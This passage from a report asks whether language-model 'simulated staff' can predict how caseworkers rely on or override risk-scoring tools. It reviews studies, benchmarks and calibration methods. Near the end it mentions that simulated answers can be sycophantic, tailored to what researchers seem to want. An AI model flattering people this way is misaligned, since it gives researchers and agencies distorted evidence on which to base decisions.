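An agency that used such a prediction to plan a trial would make the trial far too small. Suppose staff follow 50% of a tool's wrong recommendations, and a simulation predicts that a new warning would cut this to 40%. A trial would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If the warning really cuts the rate only to 45%, the trial would need about 1,560 in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

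Predictions were also less accurate for 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions, but they still matched the pooled forecasts of experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy over 276 experiments in real settings, with weaker results on topics such as ethnicity and social norms.

### Effects that real people do not show

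Simulated participants can also respond to a treatment that has no detectable effect on real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to repeat 156 published experiments with language models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

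Suppose an agency simulates 100 possible warnings, of which 30 would work on real staff. At those two rates, the simulation would pick out about 24 of the 30 that work and 58 of the 70 that don't. About 30% of its picks would work, about the same as choosing at random. This is a pessimistic case, because the two rates are maximums and may come from different models. Still, simulated participants cost so little that an agency can run enough of them to make almost any difference statistically significant. Ranking the warnings by predicted effect makes better use of what the models do well.

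Interactions are harder to predict than main effects. An interaction occurs when a treatment works differently for different people or in different situations, such as when a warning helps new caseworkers but annoys senior ones. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects in Cui and colleagues' work but only 47% of interactions. An agency deciding who should be allowed to override a tool needs to know about interactions.

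Participants in survey experiments also have little in common with staff at work. They usually read something once, answer some questions and never meet anyone affected by their answers. Correctly predicting their responses is weak evidence that a simulation can predict what a caseworker will do when she has to explain her decision to a supervisor.

### Predicting how much people differ

An override rule has to work for staff who disagree, so an agency also needs to know how their answers vary. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models predict such variation. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. For each question, the model predicts what share of a group chose each answer.

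A model scores 100 if its prediction matches the real shares and 0 if it does no better than assuming that every answer was equally popular. Suppose 70% of staff would accept a recommendation, 20% would check it and 10% would override it, and a model predicts 90%, 5% and 5%. The distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of the differences, so the model is off by (20 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 20 points. Assuming a third for each answer would be off by 36.7 points. The model has removed 45% of the error and scores about 45. (The benchmark divides by an average over each dataset, which this example skips.)

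The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, slightly worse than the invented model that overestimated acceptance by 20 points. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason did not help.

Hu and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided. Staff disagree most on borderline cases, which are also where an override rule matters most.

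The models in SimBench date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may score higher, but a more recent test still found large problems. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how researchers created a "digital twin" for each of several thousand Americans who had answered the center's surveys. Each twin was a language model given that person's characteristics, and it answered the same questions independently of the others. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

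Simulated caseworkers could mislead an agency by disagreeing with each other more or less than real ones do. Simulated junior and senior caseworkers might disagree so much that the agency thinks it needs separate rules for them. Nearly all the simulated caseworkers might also accept a warning that real caseworkers disagree about.

Changing the model does not reliably solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which the twins' answers came within five percentage points of real people's. The lists for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ, so an agency would not know in advance which model to trust on a new question.

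Twins based on long interviews have done better in some tests. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of 1,000 people in which the twins reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their own answers, a twin that is 85% as accurate matches 68% of them. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a newer study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

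### Do simulated people rely on advice as real people do?

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) studied a decision much closer to accepting or checking a score. They tried to reproduce the Rel-A.I. experiment, in which 50 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer to a question. Those words expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence. Participants then chose whether to rely on the full answer or look the matter up themselves.

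The next table compares people with three of the small models that Wang and Hu tested. It averages the published rates over the experiment's five subject areas, which ranged from mathematics to law.

| Confidence expressed | People who relied on the answer | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 10% | 20% | 93% |
| Moderate | 54% | 13% | 14% | 93% |
| Weak | 9% | 0% | 1% | 77% |

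People responded strongly to the wording. The models Qwen and Mistral nearly always looked the answer up, and another model always did. Phi mostly relied on the system's answer even when it was worded as uncertain. An agency that used Phi to test whether staff would notice a phrase like "low confidence in this score" would wrongly conclude that the phrase makes little difference.

Larger models did better with a different method, which measured the probability that the model would choose each option. The best of them, Mistral Small, was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 combinations of subject and confidence in nearly the same order as people did (correlation 0.87) but was off by 30.9 points. A model that ranks conditions well can therefore still be useless for estimating how often staff will accept a recommendation.

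Wang and Hu also checked whether the models could predict how reliance differs between subjects. Mistral Small's predicted differences were off by 8.3 points on average. A prediction based on people's average response to each level of confidence, assuming that the subject made no difference, would have been off by only 4.6 points. Repeating the experiment with another 50 people would give an expected error of about 3.5 points.

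All the models were openly available and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. The original experiment's records also lack individual choices, and Wang and Hu had to guess which question went with which confidence level. These problems alone are unlikely to explain the very large errors in the table.

### Do simulated people object for the same reasons?

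Staff who override a tool are disagreeing with it. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested whether newer models disagree the way people do. Huang took 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the user stated a position and the chatbot then challenged or endorsed it. Huang gave a simulator based on GPT-6 each conversation up to that point and had it write the user's next message.

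Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while simulated users pushed back after 27.1% of each. The following table shows why, based on another language model's judgement of whether the chatbot's position was correct.

| Chatbot's reply | Chatbot's position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Correct | 19% | 21% |
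| Challenge | Incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsement | Correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsement | Incorrect | 12% | 58% |

Real users mostly objected when the chatbot disagreed with them, whereas simulated users mostly objected when it was wrong, even if it agreed with the view they were supposed to hold. In one conversation, the chatbot endorsed a mistaken argument about black holes. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it failed.

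Simulated staff who behaved like this would make human oversight look much better than it is. Suppose a tool gives 900 correct recommendations and 100 wrong ones, and staff override them at the rates in the table's first two rows. The total number of overrides would be similar, at 238 for simulated staff and 195 for real staff, but simulated staff would catch 49 of the wrong recommendations and real staff only 24.

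The problem varies between simulators. A second GPT-based simulator and two Claude models responded to disagreement more like real users, although all three pushed back too often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 objected to half of the challenges, while real users in the same conversations objected to about a fifth. An agency would have to test both how often its simulator objects and why, because a simulator can match real users on only one of these.

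Huang tried two remedies for the main simulator. Showing it examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate closer to theirs but did not make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown did help, mainly because it stopped correcting its own side. It still disputed challenges about as often as before when it considered them wrong.

Language models also did the labelling in this study, and no human checked the labels against Huang's own definitions. Labels from one alternative judge showed almost no difference between real and simulated users in sensitivity to disagreement. The chatbot users were free to leave, whereas a caseworker has to decide the case.

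### When real participants get tired

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran nearly the same experiment on simulated and real people and reached different conclusions. A language model summarised short articles, and each participant revised the summaries to suit an audience such as children or busy managers. Two methods tried to learn the participant's preferences from these edits, and a third system did not learn.

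When GPT-4o simulated the participants, both learning methods beat the third system after one round and then stopped improving. With real participants, only one method improved over ten rounds, and Gröner and Chiou doubt that this result is meaningful. The eight people using that method showed signs of fatigue and seemed to be just deleting sentences, which made the summaries look as if they needed fewer changes.

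Real and simulated participants also edited differently. The children's summaries averaged 88 tokens (words or parts of words) after people revised them and 157 after GPT-4o did. GPT-4o rewrote too much when the researchers asked it to edit a summary without first asking it whether the summary needed editing.

Of the 64 people who finished the study, the researchers excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for not changing the first summary, which left only 30. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of writing preferences, but in a study of risk tools, people who rush or accept whatever they see are among those whose behavior the agency most needs to predict. A simulation gives little information about how many of them there will be.

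Simulated participants may also look at a screen differently than real people do. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT models with 3,431 people who had been shown images of websites, apps or diagrams and asked where they would click first. The pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53% of tasks. More detailed descriptions of the participants and a newer model with step-by-step reasoning did not meaningfully improve the match. All three researchers work for a company that runs a user-testing platform, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The finding still suggests that an agency should not rely on simulated staff to learn whether real staff will notice a warning in the corner of a screen.

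### Making simulations look human or correcting them with human data

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to deal with such errors. The first is to improve the simulation with better prompts or extra training until its answers resemble those of real people, then use it alone on new questions. They call this heuristic because a match on one task does not guarantee a match on the next. They consider it useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming an effect.

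The second approach, statistical calibration, accepts that the simulation is wrong and uses a sample of real people to measure by how much. Suppose simulated staff override the tool in 30% of 10,000 past cases. The agency also draws a separate random sample of 400 cases from the same records and has both simulated and real staff decide them. In this sample, the simulated staff override 28% and the real staff 18%. The corrected estimate is

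30% + (18% − 28%) = 20%.

The simulation overestimates the override rate by ten points in the 400 cases where the agency can check it, so the agency subtracts ten points from the simulated rate for the 10,000 cases and gets 20%. The agency can also start from the real staff's rate of 18% in the 400 cases. The simulated staff overrode two points less often in those cases than in the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer cases that staff tend to override. Adding two points to 18% also gives 20%.

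Whether this is better than using the real staff's 18% depends on how well the simulated and real staff agree on individual cases. The real staff overrode 72 of the 400 recommendations, and the simulated staff overrode 112. The table shows the 95% margin of error for three estimates.

| Estimate | Override rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real staff alone | 18% | 3.8 |
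| Corrected, if simulated staff matched all 72 real overrides | 20% | 3.1 |
| Corrected, if simulated staff matched 48 of them | 20% | 4.6 |

In the last row, using the simulation makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it, because the correction is so uncertain. A more careful method gives the simulation less weight when it agrees poorly with people. Here it would add about a third of the two-point difference to the real staff's rate, giving an estimate of 18.7% with a margin of 3.5 points. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several estimators of this kind improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between real and simulated participants.

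The size of the human sample always limits the precision. Even if the agency simulated a million decisions and the simulation matched all 72 overrides, the margin would fall only to 2.9 points, because the agency would still be measuring the simulation's error on 400 cases. Without any simulation, it would need about 600 real decisions to get a margin of 3.1 points, so the 10,000 simulated decisions replace about 200 real ones.

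### What the correction assumes

The 400 cases have to be a random sample of the cases the agency wants to know about. If supervisors choose them, or busy staff skip the long files, the ten-point gap may not apply to the rest. The agency also has to use the same model and prompt throughout. Bickley warns that companies can change or retire their models without notice, which would make an old correction useless.

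The margins in the table treat the 400 decisions as independent. If eight caseworkers made 50 decisions each and differed in how readily they override the tool, the sample would be much less informative about the whole workforce, and the true margin would be wider.

The correction also applies only under the conditions in which the agency measured it. Suppose staff can currently override freely, and the agency wants to know what would happen if they needed a supervisor's approval. Simulated staff might override 30% of recommendations under the current rule and 24% under the new one. Subtracting the same ten points would predict a real rate of 14% under the new rule, but real staff who dislike asking their supervisor might override only 5%. To learn the real rate, the agency needs some real staff working under the new rule.

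The correction also measures how staff decide old files for a study, which may differ from how they decide live cases.

Finally, simulated staff could help estimate how an override rule changes the override rate, but they cannot show whether fewer children come to harm, because they produce only decisions, not outcomes.

### Where simulated staff could be useful

Simulated staff can help an agency find unclear wording before anyone uses a rule. If a draft says that staff may override "only on the basis of information not available to the tool", the agency could ask simulated staff whether they may override because of a missed court hearing that the tool already uses. If their answers differ, the wording probably needs an example. Even if they all answer correctly, real staff may still get it wrong, as many participants did in the hiring game described earlier, so the agency should also try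 the draft on a few real people.

Simulations may also narrow the range of designs to test. An agency with 12 versions of a warning could rank them with simulated staff and test the top four on real staff. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The agency should therefore ask some experienced supervisors to rank the versions too. Including one low-ranked version in the real test would help show whether the ranking was accurate.

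Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* also suggests using simulations for pilot studies and estimating sample sizes, but warns that simulated answers can be sycophantic, meaning they match what the researcher seems to want to hear. An agency should therefore avoid telling simulated staff which version of a warning it prefers.

Some of the most important influences on real staff are hard to simulate. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers see it as an advantage that simulated respondents do not get tired, because they can answer longer questionnaires. The same trait is a serious defect for an agency that wants to know how a caseworker treats the last report of a long day. A prompt can tell the model that it is tired, has 30 cases waiting or fears a newspaper story about a child it failed to protect, but the designer has to guess how much each of these matters, which is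 what the agency was trying to find out.

Staff also change how they use a tool over months. They see it make mistakes, hear about a colleague's disciplinary hearing, and find ways around a limit on overrides, as the pretrial officers in Virginia did. The agency can learn about these changes only by watching real staff use the tool. It could introduce a rule in a few teams first and log their decisions for several months. If it records the simulation's predictions before the rule starts, it can compare them with those decisions and judge how far to trust simulated staff next time.
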